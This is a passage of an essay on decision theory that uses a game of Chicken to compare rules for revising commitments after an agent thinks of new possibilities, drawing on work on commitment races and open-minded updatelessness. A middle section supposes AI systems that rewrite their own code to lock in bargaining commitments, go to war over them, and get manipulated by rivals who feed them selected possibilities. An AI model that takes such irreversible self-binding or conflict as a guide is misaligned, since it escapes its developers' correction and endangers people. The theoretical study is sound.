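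Their approach also loses a long-run guarantee of standard Bayesianism, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows. Under that guarantee, an agent's predictions come to agree with those of the true hypothesis. This can fail if people keep proposing false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far. For example, someone might see ten tosses of a fair coin and propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. If the agent gives this proposal odds of 1 to 99 relative to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and then counts the ten tosses as evidence, the odds become 1,024 to 99 in the proposal's favour. The next toss may refute it, but someone can then propose another that fits all eleven tosses.

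The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data that the agent already had. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had assigned those data the same probability that the agent did, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 until the next toss. This is much like forbidding Alice to count the dare in favour of crazy predictors, though the paper's aim is to find the truth and Alice's is to keep a threat. So even someone with no interest in commitments can have a reason to set old evidence aside when a new idea arrives.

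### Putting a value on the unknown

To choose a policy, Alice needs to know how probable the catch-all is and how well the policy would do if the catch-all were true. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give a model in which a person has both a probability and a utility for things she can't yet describe. In their earlier model of reverse Bayesianism, she has neither, and at every stage she acts as though she will never discover anything more, however often she has been wrong about that before.

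In their main example, a patient must choose between two drugs for the same condition. Each may succeed or fail, and the patient adds a third possibility, "none of the above", which might cover one unforeseen side effect, several, or none. A state of the world specifies each drug's outcome, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and she can fully describe only four of them.

Karni and Vierø infer people's probabilities and utilities from their choices, so they consider only bets that someone could settle. Someone can promise to deliver the new consequence, whatever it is, in a state where one turns up, but not in a state where nothing new does. They prove that if the patient's preferences among such bets satisfy certain consistency conditions, she chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility, with a single number for the utility of the unknown. The number is low if she fears the unknown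 and high if it excites her.

Suppose the old drug succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails, and years of use have convinced her that it has no unforeseen effects. The new drug succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and does something unforeseen with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen outcome u, the old drug is worth 0.7 and the new one 0.8 + 0.1u. She should take the old drug only if u is below −1. In that case she would bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed but still refuse to take it. Karni and Vierø point out that an observer could infer from this pattern that she is aware of her own unawareness, because it would make no sense if success and failure were the only possibilities she recognized.

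Karni and Vierø allow a person's probability for the catch-all for the unknown to fall, stay the same or rise after a discovery. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth could conclude that less remained to be found, but discovering atoms or the structure of DNA made scientists realize how much more they didn't know. If the catch-all's probability stays the same or rises, the probability for the new discovery has to come from possibilities the person could already describe, and she reduces the probabilities of all of those by the same proportion.

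Karni and Vierø's model doesn't quite fit Alice's discovery. Its catch-all stands for unknown consequences, and Alice knows what a crash is. The model would already include a state in which she drives on and crashes, so she could have given that state some probability without thinking of crazy predictors. She lacked an explanation of how it could happen. She can still borrow the idea of assigning a value to the unknown, as long as she applies it to unknown types of predictor.

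As with p, Alice can't infer this value from her choices, because she needs it to make them. She could estimate it from her record instead. If unforeseen opponents turned up in 3 of her last 20 games, and always daring would have lost her 5 on average against them, she might use a probability of 0.15 and a loss of 5. But her record contains only the surprises she noticed, and the next one may be nothing like them.

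### Does a catch-all make revision unnecessary?

The following figures are invented. Alice gives the catch-all probability q and expects that always daring would cost her 5 if it were true. Daring costs nothing against a normal predictor, and swerving when dared always costs 1. Then

U(always dare) = −5q
U(swerve when dared) = −1

and she commits to dare only if q is below 0.2. She doesn't need to know what the catch-all contains, but the threshold depends heavily on her guess about how bad it is. If she expected the unknown to cost 2, the threshold would be 0.5. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which any act open to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every act that is not open to surprises. If only daring were open to an unfavourable surprise, Alice would never dare under that model, however small q was.

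A commenter on the essay by Macé and colleagues thought that this kind of calculation was all Alice needed. The commenter argued that in the usual game of Chicken, any means of revoking a commitment gives up value, because the opponent may commit in the meantime. If Alice is sure that her opponent is rational, she should commit. If she knows that her model is imperfect, she can be more cautious, but this means she has different probabilities now, and she should choose the best policy according to them. She can't use what she is about to learn as a reason, because a rational agent cannot expect new evidence to shift its probabilities in a particular direction.

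Macé and colleagues agreed that Alice should include a catch-all and that it could save her from some bad commitments. But she must still decide what to do once she thinks of the crazy type in particular. She can keep judging her commitment by the prior of her less aware self, or judge it by the prior she should have had. They added that an agent can expect its awareness to grow without expecting any policy to look better or worse as a result.

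The catch-all doesn't settle this. If q is 0.15, always daring is worth −0.75, so Alice commits to it. Suppose she estimated the loss at 5 because she thought the missing type was equally likely to crash into her, a loss of 10, or to give way as normal predictors do, a loss of 0. She then thinks of the crazy type and, for simplicity, gives it the whole 0.15. Always daring is now worth −1.5, and she would do better to swerve when dared. If she had thought of a harmless type instead, always daring would have been worth 0. On average her estimate stays at −0.75, as the commenter's principle requires, but discovering the crazy type would change her policy.

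This could not have happened with a q below 0.1. Even if every unknown predictor crashed into her, her expected loss from always daring would be less than 1, so she could keep her commitment whatever she found in the catch-all. A small enough catch-all therefore makes revision unnecessary, provided that she trusts her estimate of its size and can't lose more than 10. But she may stop trusting that estimate. Suppose q is 0.05 and the crazy type takes 0.02 of it, but the discovery leads her to raise the remaining catch-all to 0.2. Her expected loss from always daring is then 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, mostly because of types she still hasn't thought of.

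The commenter was right that Alice can make a definite choice at time 0 without knowing what she will discover. But that choice can include how to respond to discoveries. She can plan to dare no matter what comes to mind, or to do whatever her revised prior recommends, and she can compare these policies before the game.

### Branches that are not on the map

The comparison requires Alice to have some attitude towards her more aware self. Steele and Stefánsson consider the same problem in their reply to Laurie Paul, who counts having a child as a transformative experience. They hold that a person facing such a choice anticipates awareness growth. She doesn't yet know what all the possible outcomes are, let alone which one will occur. They argue that the principles of rational choice can be extended to cover this situation.

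The reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for ordinary belief, is a natural one to extend to awareness growth. It requires a person's present probability for something to match the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. The extended version would require Alice to value a policy now at the average of the values she expects to give it after thinking of more possibilities. Her −0.75 satisfies this, since it lies halfway between −1.5 and 0. She can form such an expectation without a description of the crazy type, as long as she has an opinion about how far discoveries tend to move her estimates.

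To keep her threat, the agent should average how she would later rate the policy from time 0, not how she would rate swerving once a predictor has dared. She should also leave out any later judgement she expects to be corrupt, such as the one Odysseus would form while listening to the Sirens.

Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, retells Odysseus's story as one of discovery. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent may face, with branches that end in outcomes. Naive sailors draw a tree with two branches, one for sailing past the Sirens' island and arriving early and one for going round it and arriving late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus that the first branch divides again, because a sailor who hears the singing may stay on the island and die. She then adds a branch on which the crew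 stop their ears with wax, and another on which he has himself tied to the mast and listens. Her advice adds new possibilities to his tree, rather than telling him which of the known ones is true.

Hammond calls this growth enlivenment. An agent that expects it can mark a point on a branch where the tree might grow, even if it can't draw what would grow there. In place of the missing part it puts a number, its estimate of how well things would go from there. If the probability of growth is η, the value of the branch at that point is

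(1 − η) × (value of the branch as drawn) + η × (estimated value of the missing part)

With η = 0.15 and a missing part worth −5, the branch on which Alice always dares is worth 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−5) = −0.75, the same as before. Hammond differs from Karni and Vierø mainly in what the agent must have in mind. Their patient can list nine states that together cover everything. Hammond doubts that an agent with limited powers could make a complete list, so Hammond's agent chooses the best act in a partial tree and revises the tree before each later decision.

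Chess programs use similar estimates, because they can't follow every line of play to the end. A program may look a few moves ahead and then score each position by playing many random games from it and averaging the results. But it can do this only because it has been given the rules. Alice can't sample what lies beyond a branch she can't draw, so she has much less basis for her −5. Hammond accepts that such an estimate can be as arbitrary as any other subjective probability, and suggests that working through a few detailed scenarios might improve it.

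Hammond's procedure is not updateless, either. At each decision the agent ignores earlier plans and considers only what would be best from that point on. If Alice followed it, she would not keep to her threat unless she had welded her steering wheel before the game.

### Delay, conditions, escape clauses and deference

An agent who expects discoveries can allow for them in several ways, each of which makes its commitment a little easier to doubt. We can compare these ways using Alice's invented figures: the catch-all has probability 0.15, whatever she thinks of is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and committing outright to dare is worth −0.75.

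She could delay committing until the idea comes to her. If it is the crazy type, she will plan to swerve and lose 1, and if it is harmless, she will plan to dare and lose nothing, so waiting is worth −0.5. But she has no threat while she waits. Suppose that with probability r her opponent commits to daring before she is ready, forcing her to swerve. Waiting is then worth −0.5 − 0.5r, which beats committing at once only if r is below 1/2. Macé and colleagues worry about this pressure to commit early.

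Delay also has no obvious end, because one discovery can make it seem more worthwhile to wait for the next. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, imagines Hal, a programmer considering a contract for the summer. If Hal hears of a programming language he didn't know existed, he may conclude that there is much more he hasn't heard of, and become less willing to sign anything.

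She could instead commit to a flexible instruction that specifies what to do under various conditions. Hal also plans to get a phone in six months, which his mother will buy for him. If he is unsure only about prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each price, and he gains nothing by waiting to decide. But if a better phone exists that he has never heard of, he can't include it in his instruction. Piermont proves that a fully aware agent will always accept some flexible instruction. An agent who would rather pay to delay than accept any flexible instruction must know that it is unaware of something.

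The proof concerns choices like Hal's, where nobody reacts to the plan. Alice's opponents do react, but a flexible instruction need not weaken her threat. If she promises to drive on unless the other car already has crash damage, a normal predictor in an undamaged car knows that she will drive on. However, the instruction protects her only from dangers she can describe, so it doesn't reduce the expected loss of 0.75 from those she can't.

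An escape clause covers what the instruction leaves out. Alice might commit to drive on unless a referee certifies that her opponent belongs to some dangerous type she had not thought of. Suppose the referee always recognizes a dangerous type, but would also wrongly certify a fraction e of the opponents who would otherwise have given way. Those opponents foresee the mistake and dare her. She then loses 1 to the dangerous type, which has probability 0.075, and 1 to a fraction e of the rest:

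−0.075 − 0.925e

If e is 0.1, the clause is worth about −0.17, much better than committing outright. If e is 1, it is worth −1, no better than promising to swerve. E would be 1 if the referee certified anyone who dared, because a normal predictor could then trigger the clause by daring. The clause therefore has to depend on something a normal predictor can't easily bring about. Alice also needs a referee who can recognize a danger she couldn't describe when she wrote the clause, and for many discoveries there won't be one.

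Finally, she could defer to her later self and do whatever the open-minded rule recommends after the discovery. This needs no referee and loses no time. If the idea always reaches her before she has to act, and her opponents read her perfectly, deference is worth −0.5, because she gives way after the harmful discovery and drives on after the harmless one. But an opponent now has to predict what she will think of and what prior she will set. Suppose that, after a harmless discovery, a fraction m of opponents wrongly expect her to give way. They dare, she drives on, and they crash. Deference is then worth

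0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10m) = −0.5 − 5m

which is worse than committing outright if m is more than 0.05. Her result is so sensitive to misreading because each mistake ends in a crash, whereas an opponent who beats her to a commitment costs her only 1. Deference therefore suits an agent whose opponents can examine how it sets its priors. An agent that others find hard to read may do better with a narrow escape clause, or by committing outright if its catch-all is small.

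### What an AI system should settle first

One writer on AI safety has proposed that AI systems should become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain, such as acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about how the others would choose. Such an agent commits itself based on guesses about distant strangers, and it may never find out whether it guessed badly. Under the proposal, developers should at least begin to think in advance about how open-minded an AI system's commitments should be.

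An AI system that leaves this too late might commit closed-mindedly to a bad bargaining policy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose Alice fears a breakdown and commits to accept any offer above $2. A proposer who knows this offers her slightly more than $2 and keeps nearly $8. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a policy that Alice had not thought of, which is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. For example, she would accept an offer of $3 with a probability slightly below 5/7, so the proposer, who keeps $7 if she accepts, would expect less than the $5 from an even split. If she had known of this policy, she would have preferred it and had more bargaining power.

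The writer objects to leaving the whole question to AI systems, even though they may come to reason better than people do, because the first systems will start from some attitude to such questions and will shape their successors accordingly. A system could excel at every task people know how to grade and still commit itself on a foolish basis. Tests of ability can't easily show whether its attitude is good, because there is no agreed way to check an answer about what an agent should have believed at time 0.

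The writer also thinks that open-mindedness should extend beyond new possibilities to any improvement that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse. This is hard to specify. Suppose an AI system commits to do what a wiser version of itself would have wanted at time 0, and defines "wiser" as having all the hypotheses and principles for setting priors that it has come to accept by the time it acts. If it later decides that rational belief shouldn't take the form of a prior at all, the commitment still requires it to use one, because its definition of "wiser" only allows for new priors.

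No system could anticipate every such change, and competition might force it to commit before it had finished trying. The writer therefore asks how detailed a definition must be to be safe enough to lock in, given the downsides of refining it further. A system could answer with a calculation like Alice's, comparing the loss it expects from waiting with the loss it expects from a flaw it hasn't noticed. To estimate the second loss, it would again have to estimate what a catch-all contains.

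## When another agent controls what is discovered

A rival who knows that Alice will reconsider her plan when she thinks of a new possibility can try to control which possibilities she thinks of. Rivals also give her a reason to settle on a plan before she has thought of many possibilities.

### The race to commit first

In a game of Chicken, if Alice throws out her steering wheel and her opponent sees her do it, he has to swerve. He could have done the same, so each wants to be first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) named this situation in *The Commitment Races problem*. It arises among agents who choose acts only for their expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats regardless of how the threats came about. Concern for reputation often restrains them. For example, even a child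 who thinks only of consequences will refuse to give a bully his lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. But reputation may matter too little to restrain them when a single encounter has very high stakes.

Being first depends on what each side knew when it committed, not on the time. If the opponent throws out his steering wheel at eleven and Alice throws out hers at noon without having looked at his car, his commitment doesn't influence hers, and they crash. If she had looked, she would have swerved, so she has a reason to commit before she learns much about him.

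Suppose Alice thinks that a fraction *a* of opponents have already committed without looking at her, and that the rest will commit if she waits. Committing now is worth −10*a* to her and waiting is worth −1, so she commits if *a* is below 1/10. Her opponent's payoffs mirror hers, so he reasons the same way. If each thinks the chance that the other has already committed is below 1/10, both commit and each loses 10.

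Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have different ideas of what bullying is, and when they meet many years later, they go to war. In an invented numerical example, the two systems must divide $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each system $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is two thirds of $100 for the first system and two thirds of $50 for the second. If the first system has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second the Nash solution, they demand $66.67 and $50. These demands exceed the total by $16.67, and each system regards the other's demand as bullying.

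Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit while they are still ignorant, when they may be less wise than we are now. He adds that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

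Greater intelligence may not help much either. Martín Soto, discussing his essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), says that a machine finds it easier to beat a human at the board game Go as it becomes more capable, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because cleverer agents find better ways both to cooperate and to trick each other. A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has committed. The writer of that essay then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and still claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments, like the $16.67, from escalating into disaster.

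Macé and colleagues developed open-mindedness with this race in mind. If Alice can later correct a hasty commitment, the haste does less harm, and she needn't be afraid to keep thinking. But a rival can exploit her willingness to correct it.

### A dare that changes Alice's mind

In the original game, suppose that Alice would settle on p = 0.5 if she thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor foresees that she would then swerve, so it dares in order to give her the idea. She will swerve if she concludes that, taking crazy predictors into account, swerving would have been the better plan from the start, even if she isn't convinced that this predictor is crazy.

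The table gives Alice's payoffs once she has made the discovery, for each reply she might plan to give.

| Reply after the discovery | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares (ddd) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerves (dds) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent awareness growth-exploitable if, for some priors and some type of adversary, its criterion for choosing policies has two results:

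1. The adversary's optimal policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Given that the agent is facing this adversary, the policies that are best after the discovery yield strictly less than those that were best before it. (The agent makes both evaluations in its new awareness state.)

The normal predictor meets the first condition, because its best response to dds is to dare, and the dare makes Alice aware of crazy predictors. The second condition is also met, because in the column for a normal predictor her new policy gets −1 and her old one would have got 0. So EA-OMU, the rule she is following, is exploitable.

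Alice doesn't know which type she is facing, so she can't choose her reply from that column alone. The definition uses the column to measure what she loses to the adversary that brought about her discovery. At p = 0.05 she would have driven on and the predictor could not have exploited her, but her rule still counts as exploitable because the definition requires only that some prior allow her to be exploited.

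### Why no rule can guarantee both

The game of Chicken shows that no rule can always choose the best policy by an agent's revised prior and also never leave the agent exploitable. If p is above 1/10, every policy that is best by Alice's revised prior has her swerve after the discovery, since daring is worth at most −10p, which is below −1. But if she would swerve, a normal predictor dares, and both conditions for exploitability hold. She can avoid exploitation only by daring, which is not the best policy by her revised prior.

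The same conflict can arise in other games. Let revising the plan cost the agent L against the adversary that brings about the discovery, and let it save the agent G against everyone else, who has probability p. Revising is better overall if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

and it still loses L to the adversary. In Chicken, L is 1 and G is 9, because swerving turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 1. The inequality then holds when p is above 1/10, as before. There is no conflict if the discovery saves the agent nothing elsewhere, because the agent then has no reason to revise.

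The conflict exists because Alice has to respond the same way to two kinds of opponent she can't tell apart. If crazy predictors drove red cars and normal ones never did, she could swerve for red cars and drive on against the rest. She would lose 1 to the crazy predictors and nothing to the normal ones, and nobody could exploit her.

### Refusing to be exploited

Macé and colleagues also define unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU), a rule that puts safety from exploitation first. An agent that follows it accepts the policies that EA-OMU recommends, unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies it found acceptable before the discovery.

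UE-OMU differs from closed-mindedness. It lets Alice pour away the billionaire's toxin if she learns that her medicine would make it deadly and no adversary profits from her pouring it away. But in Chicken, revising her plan would let a normal predictor exploit her, so she keeps to the old plan and dares, as a closed-minded Alice would. She loses 10 against a crazy predictor. At p = 0.5, her policy is worth −5 by her revised prior, whereas another policy would have given her −1. Because normal predictors never dare her, she crashes every time she makes the discovery.

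UE-OMU also ignores how likely the exploiter is. Suppose Alice concludes that 99 predictors in 100 are crazy. The remaining one could still exploit her if she revised her policy, so she dares. This lowers her expected payoff from −1 to −9.9, a loss of 8.9, to prevent a rare opponent from taking 1.

Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU because they think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. They seem right about this game. The benefit of deterring normal predictors is already part of the expected utility of daring, which is why that policy is best when p is low. An agent who adds a separate ban on exploitation counts the benefit twice. If Alice would attract more rivals by becoming known for giving way, that is also a consequence of her policy and counts towards its expected utility. If those rivals would lower her expected utility by more than the 4 she gains by swerving at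 p = 0.5, then daring is the better policy by her revised prior, and she dares under EA-OMU.

Kokotajlo has considered giving an agent a nearly absolute constraint against being exploited. A critic replied that the constraint deters only rivals who respond to it, and that some rivals may have committed to pressing their demands regardless. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent with this constraint could still be harmed. He pointed out that nobody can exploit a rock, but exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, and people can do nasty things without benefiting.

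Alice may have a cheaper way to deter normal predictors. Macé and colleagues consider only policies that prescribe a definite act, but she could leave her reply partly to chance, as Yudkowsky's policy does for unfair offers. If she swerves when dared with probability y, a normal predictor expects −10(1 − y) from daring and −1 from swerving. It therefore swerves as long as y is below 0.9. Alice can plan to swerve just under nine times in ten and still deter it. Against a crazy predictor she then loses about

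0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

instead of 10. Her policy is worth about −1.9p, which is better than −1 for any p up to about 0.53. In that range she can have the best policy and be unexploitable too.

This works only if the predictor can foresee her odds but not the result of the dice roll. If it also foresees the result, it dares whenever she is going to swerve, and at p = 0.5 the policy is worth −1.4, which is worse than swerving every time. The predictor in the original game has perfect foresight, so the conflict remains there. Even with the weaker predictor, the conflict returns once p is above 0.53.

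### Getting into someone else's prior

Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness would end commitment races, and he argued the point in the discussion under the essay by Macé and colleagues. When he first wrote about the races, he already thought that going updateless would solve only part of the problem. It stops rivals from influencing an agent through ordinary evidence. But an open-minded agent keeps revising its prior as it thinks of more, and rivals can influence that. (He had a similar worry about what agents discover by reasoning.)

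He imagined a rival who behaves in a strange way that the agent had never considered. The agent adds this behaviour to its prior, perhaps with considerable probability. The rival can therefore commit to a strange strategy under which the agent does much better by giving way than by holding out. Once the agent learns of the strategy, it revises its prior, concludes that it should have planned to give way, and does so. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to commit to something strange as soon as possible, so the race to commit starts again.

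Kokotajlo found it plausible that a rival would have more difficulty influencing such a prior than the current beliefs of an agent who updates. The prior does not change at all if the agent had already considered the rival's behaviour. He wanted to see how much of the problem this solved, and he was sure that it did not solve everything.

Defenders of EA-OMU replied that they didn't see why the exploitability he described was objectionable. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had thought them likely enough, she would have planned to swerve. Normal predictors would have taken advantage of this, and she would have got the same −1, so discovering the possibility late left her no worse off.

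Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation. Suppose someone finds out that you give in to threats. He threatens you, and you give in and wish you had never been born. You, too, would have wanted to give in if you had known from the beginning that he would threaten you. Kokotajlo also asked what the proposal achieved, since a rival could still threaten an open-minded agent and count on its growing awareness to make it give in.

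The defenders answered that they meant Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had known that crazy predictors were *possible*, not merely if she had been sure that her opponent would dare. If she were sure her opponent would dare whatever she planned, she would always swerve, but if she knows only that some predictors may be crazy, her choice still depends on p. They asked Kokotajlo whether he thought an agent should never swerve, however probable it thought crazy opponents were.

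The proposal's defenders said that it lets an agent act on the plan that is best by its more aware prior, whereas a closed-minded agent would be stuck with a worse one. An agent who knows it can do this has less reason to fear further thought. They also said that it gives other people different incentives than updating does, because those people can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of beforehand.

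Kokotajlo is right that the race continues, and the defenders don't show otherwise. If Alice's revised p will be above 1/10, a normal predictor profits by causing the discovery. But he overstates how easily a threat works, because a rival cannot make her yield just by threatening her in a new way. If she judges from the standpoint of time 0 that only one opponent in twenty would have carried out such a threat regardless, she holds out, and the rival has wasted his effort. An updating agent would have yielded in both cases.

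### Telling Alice only half of it

The defenders' claim about incentives is harder to accept, because a rival can choose which possibilities to reveal. Suppose that, besides crazy predictors, there are bluffers, who always dare but swerve at the last moment if Alice drives on. If she knew about both types, she would give each a probability of 0.06. By driving on, she would lose nothing against a bluffer and 10 against a crazy predictor, so driving on would be worth −0.6. Swerving when dared would be worth −1, so she should drive on.

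Now suppose a normal predictor makes her think of crazy predictors but not of bluffers. She correctly judges that 12% of predictors dare whatever she does, but she assumes all of them would crash into her. Driving on now seems worth −1.2, so she swerves. If the predictor had told her nothing, she would have kept to her original plan and driven on, which was the right choice according to the fuller prior.

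Alice would have wanted to know about both types, but she would rather have known about neither than about crazy predictors alone. The defenders' claim therefore holds if a rival reveals everything relevant or the agent can work out the rest unaided, but not if the rival chooses what to leave out. The earlier dare accidentally misled Alice by bringing only one of two missing types to mind. A rival can do this on purpose, so she has to ask who benefits when she thinks of a new possibility.

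### Opponents who make themselves crazy

The defenders also treat the frequency of crazy predictors as fixed in advance. In the game that Macé and colleagues describe, chance picks the predictor's type, and Alice's policy has no effect on it. Kokotajlo's rivals, by contrast, make themselves crazy because they expect it to work.

A commenter on Soto's essay illustrated the difficulty with HawkBot, a program that always dares. Both yielding to HawkBot and refusing to yield look wrong. Yielding is better than crashing, but if your opponents predict that you would yield to HawkBot, they will turn themselves into HawkBot. If you refuse to yield, you become much like HawkBot yourself, and two such players get the worst result.

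Alice's best policy depends on why each opponent became crazy. Suppose that 4 predictors in 100 dare because they enjoy crashing. Another 30 lock their steering because they foresee that Alice will give way to a driver who has done so. If she counts all the crazy predictors, she finds 34 in 100, and she swerves. But the expected utility of a policy depends on the probability of each outcome *given that policy*. If her policy were to drive on regardless, the 30 would foresee this and leave their steering alone, and only the 4 would hit her. Driving on is therefore worth −0.4 and swerving −1, so she should drive on.

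In effect, the 30 are normal predictors who dare in an elaborate way. Alice can take the possibility of locked steering seriously and still refuse to swerve, if she asks how many drivers would have locked their steering against someone who never swerves. This is a better defence than UE-OMU because it still lets her swerve if predictors who enjoy crashing turn out to be common enough.

The defence fails against a rival who commits without looking at Alice. Suppose the 30 locked their steering because they had heard that most drivers give way. Then 34 predictors in 100 will hit her if she drives on, whatever anyone could have foreseen about her. Driving on is worth −3.4, so she should swerve. These rivals have won the race in Kokotajlo's sense, since their commitments do not depend on hers. They took a risk, because a rival with locked steering loses 10 whenever he meets a driver who holds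 out. He does better than a rival who always swerves only if fewer than one driver in ten holds out.

Even here, Alice's answer may depend on her decision theory. Macé and colleagues leave open how to calculate the probability of an outcome given a policy, noting that different theories do it differently. Suppose most drivers reason exactly as Alice does. Her decision to hold out is then strong evidence that they hold out too, in which case the 30 rivals would have heard that drivers don't give way and would not have locked their steering. An agent who treats its own choice as evidence could therefore conclude that driving on is worth −0.4 after all, while one who considers only what its policy would cause calculates −3.4.

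The defenders' reply therefore holds only in part when a rival creates the possibility. If the rival's commitment depends on Alice's policy, a fully aware Alice would not have yielded, and an open-minded Alice shouldn't either. If the commitment doesn't depend on her policy, a fully aware Alice would have yielded, as the defenders say, but rivals then have a reason to commit early and blindly, as Kokotajlo says.

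### Fixing the prior by principle

Alice might resist manipulation by deciding in advance how she will set her priors, but how well this works depends on the principle she uses. Under the principle of indifference, p rose from 1/2 to 3/4 when she counted three kinds of crazy predictor instead of one, so a rival can raise p by supplying examples. If her loss from a crash were only 1.5, making her threshold 2/3, the extra examples would make her swerve even though she had learned nothing about how common any of these predictors are.

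She is harder to manipulate if she bases her estimates on the processes that produce opponents. Her estimate of 0.049 for p came from her beliefs about how often evolution produces drivers who dare regardless. Two more examples of such drivers would only divide the 0.049 into smaller parts, unless they revealed a process she had overlooked. The principle should also require her to estimate how common each kind of driver would be if she never gave way. Otherwise, rivals can raise p by locking their steering.

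Macé and colleagues allow an agent's principles to change as it reflects, and a rival can try to exploit that too. In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky said that an updateless agent doesn't have to fear information. He argued that it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted, so information should harm it only if some perverse agent punishes it for knowing, even though doing so also harms the punisher. Soto agreed that the agent can safely learn, but said that it still has to decide beforehand which acts should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it. He knows of no rule for choosing how much dependence to allow that works whatever the agent believes. The case of the 30 drivers supports him, since Alice has to judge whether they looked at her before locking their steering.

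An agent could also commit to how it will reason with other parties, and leave the probabilities until they meet. In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Jesse Clifton suggests such a commitment to Kokotajlo. The agent commits to using some protocol with any future bargaining partner to agree on a model of the world, and then applying a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. It can keep refining its beliefs until then. Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable, but asked what would happen with partners who were otherwise cooperative but didn't want to agree on a model. He was also wary because other commitments had seemed good to him and turned out to be dangerous.

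Clifton proposed letting a partner's reasons change the agreement if they convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea as long as the module neither gave in to bullying nor bullied others. He thought it should reason about universal principles and about solutions that people tend to settle on without communicating, rather than choose whatever has the best expected outcome given the agent's current beliefs.

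In the dispute over $100, such a module might accept an argument that an even split is fairer, but it would not treat the other system's commitment to demanding $66.67 as a reason to pay up. This protects the agent from rivals who commit in order to influence it. But a module that never considers what will happen if the agent holds out will also resist opponents who can't be influenced, even if 99 in 100 opponents are of this kind. UE-OMU has the same flaw. Alice would do better to use principles to set p and then use p to choose her policy.

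Even this doesn't protect Alice from an opponent who does the same. Suppose she concludes from her principles that only 5% of opponents will hold out regardless, and her opponent concludes the same from his about drivers like her. Each commits to driving on before learning the other's plan, and they crash. Neither has manipulated the other, and each has followed a reasonable method. Soto says he has read no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them avoid such failures.

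## Whether ordinary evidence should also revise the prior

A prior can be bad even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose Alice had always known about crazy predictors but had given them a probability of 0.9 on a whim. She would have nothing to discover, so under the rule that Macé and colleagues define, she would never choose again. Abram Demski, in *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), extends open-mindedness to priors like this one. LessWrong's entry on open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the idea broadly as allowing "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence".

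### A mugging every week on one coin

In Demski's opening case, Omega offers Alice the counterfactual mugging with stakes of $100 against $10,000, and she loses the toss and pays. A week later Omega returns, says it is still using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have predicted which weeks she would pay and given her $10,000 in each of those weeks.

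Judged before the toss, each weekly payment is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

whatever she does in the other weeks, so an updateless Alice who pays once pays every time. (Demski assumes that she can afford it, that each dollar is worth the same to her, and that she discounts the future enough to keep the total finite.) Over fifty years, ignoring the discount, she hands over $260,000 because she had an even chance of $26 million. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who were happy to pay at first will feel like fools, giving up real money for a world that never existed.

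This feeling is hard to turn into an argument. Alice learned how the coin fell in the first week and has learned nothing relevant since, so if she would have accepted the whole series before the toss, she has no new reason to stop in the hundredth week. One commenter compared the series to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another thought the terms were still a good bet over fifty years. Demski granted in the discussion that the case persuades only people who already share his intuition, and that his other example makes the point better.

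### Lizard World

Philosophers who discuss counterfactual mugging usually stipulate that the agent's prior matches the story, with a fair coin and an honest Omega. Demski asks how the agent came to have such a convenient prior. A more realistic agent, Alice, started with a vague idea of the world, gathered evidence, and became confident that she was dealing with Omega. But an updateless agent judges policies by her prior, so this confidence isn't enough to make her pay. Her prior must also contain nothing else that affects how she should treat Omega.

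Suppose it gave her an even chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. Alice ends up on Earth, where she meets Omega once and loses the toss. Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. Then

U(pay) = (1 − ε) × $4,950
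U(refuse) = ε × R
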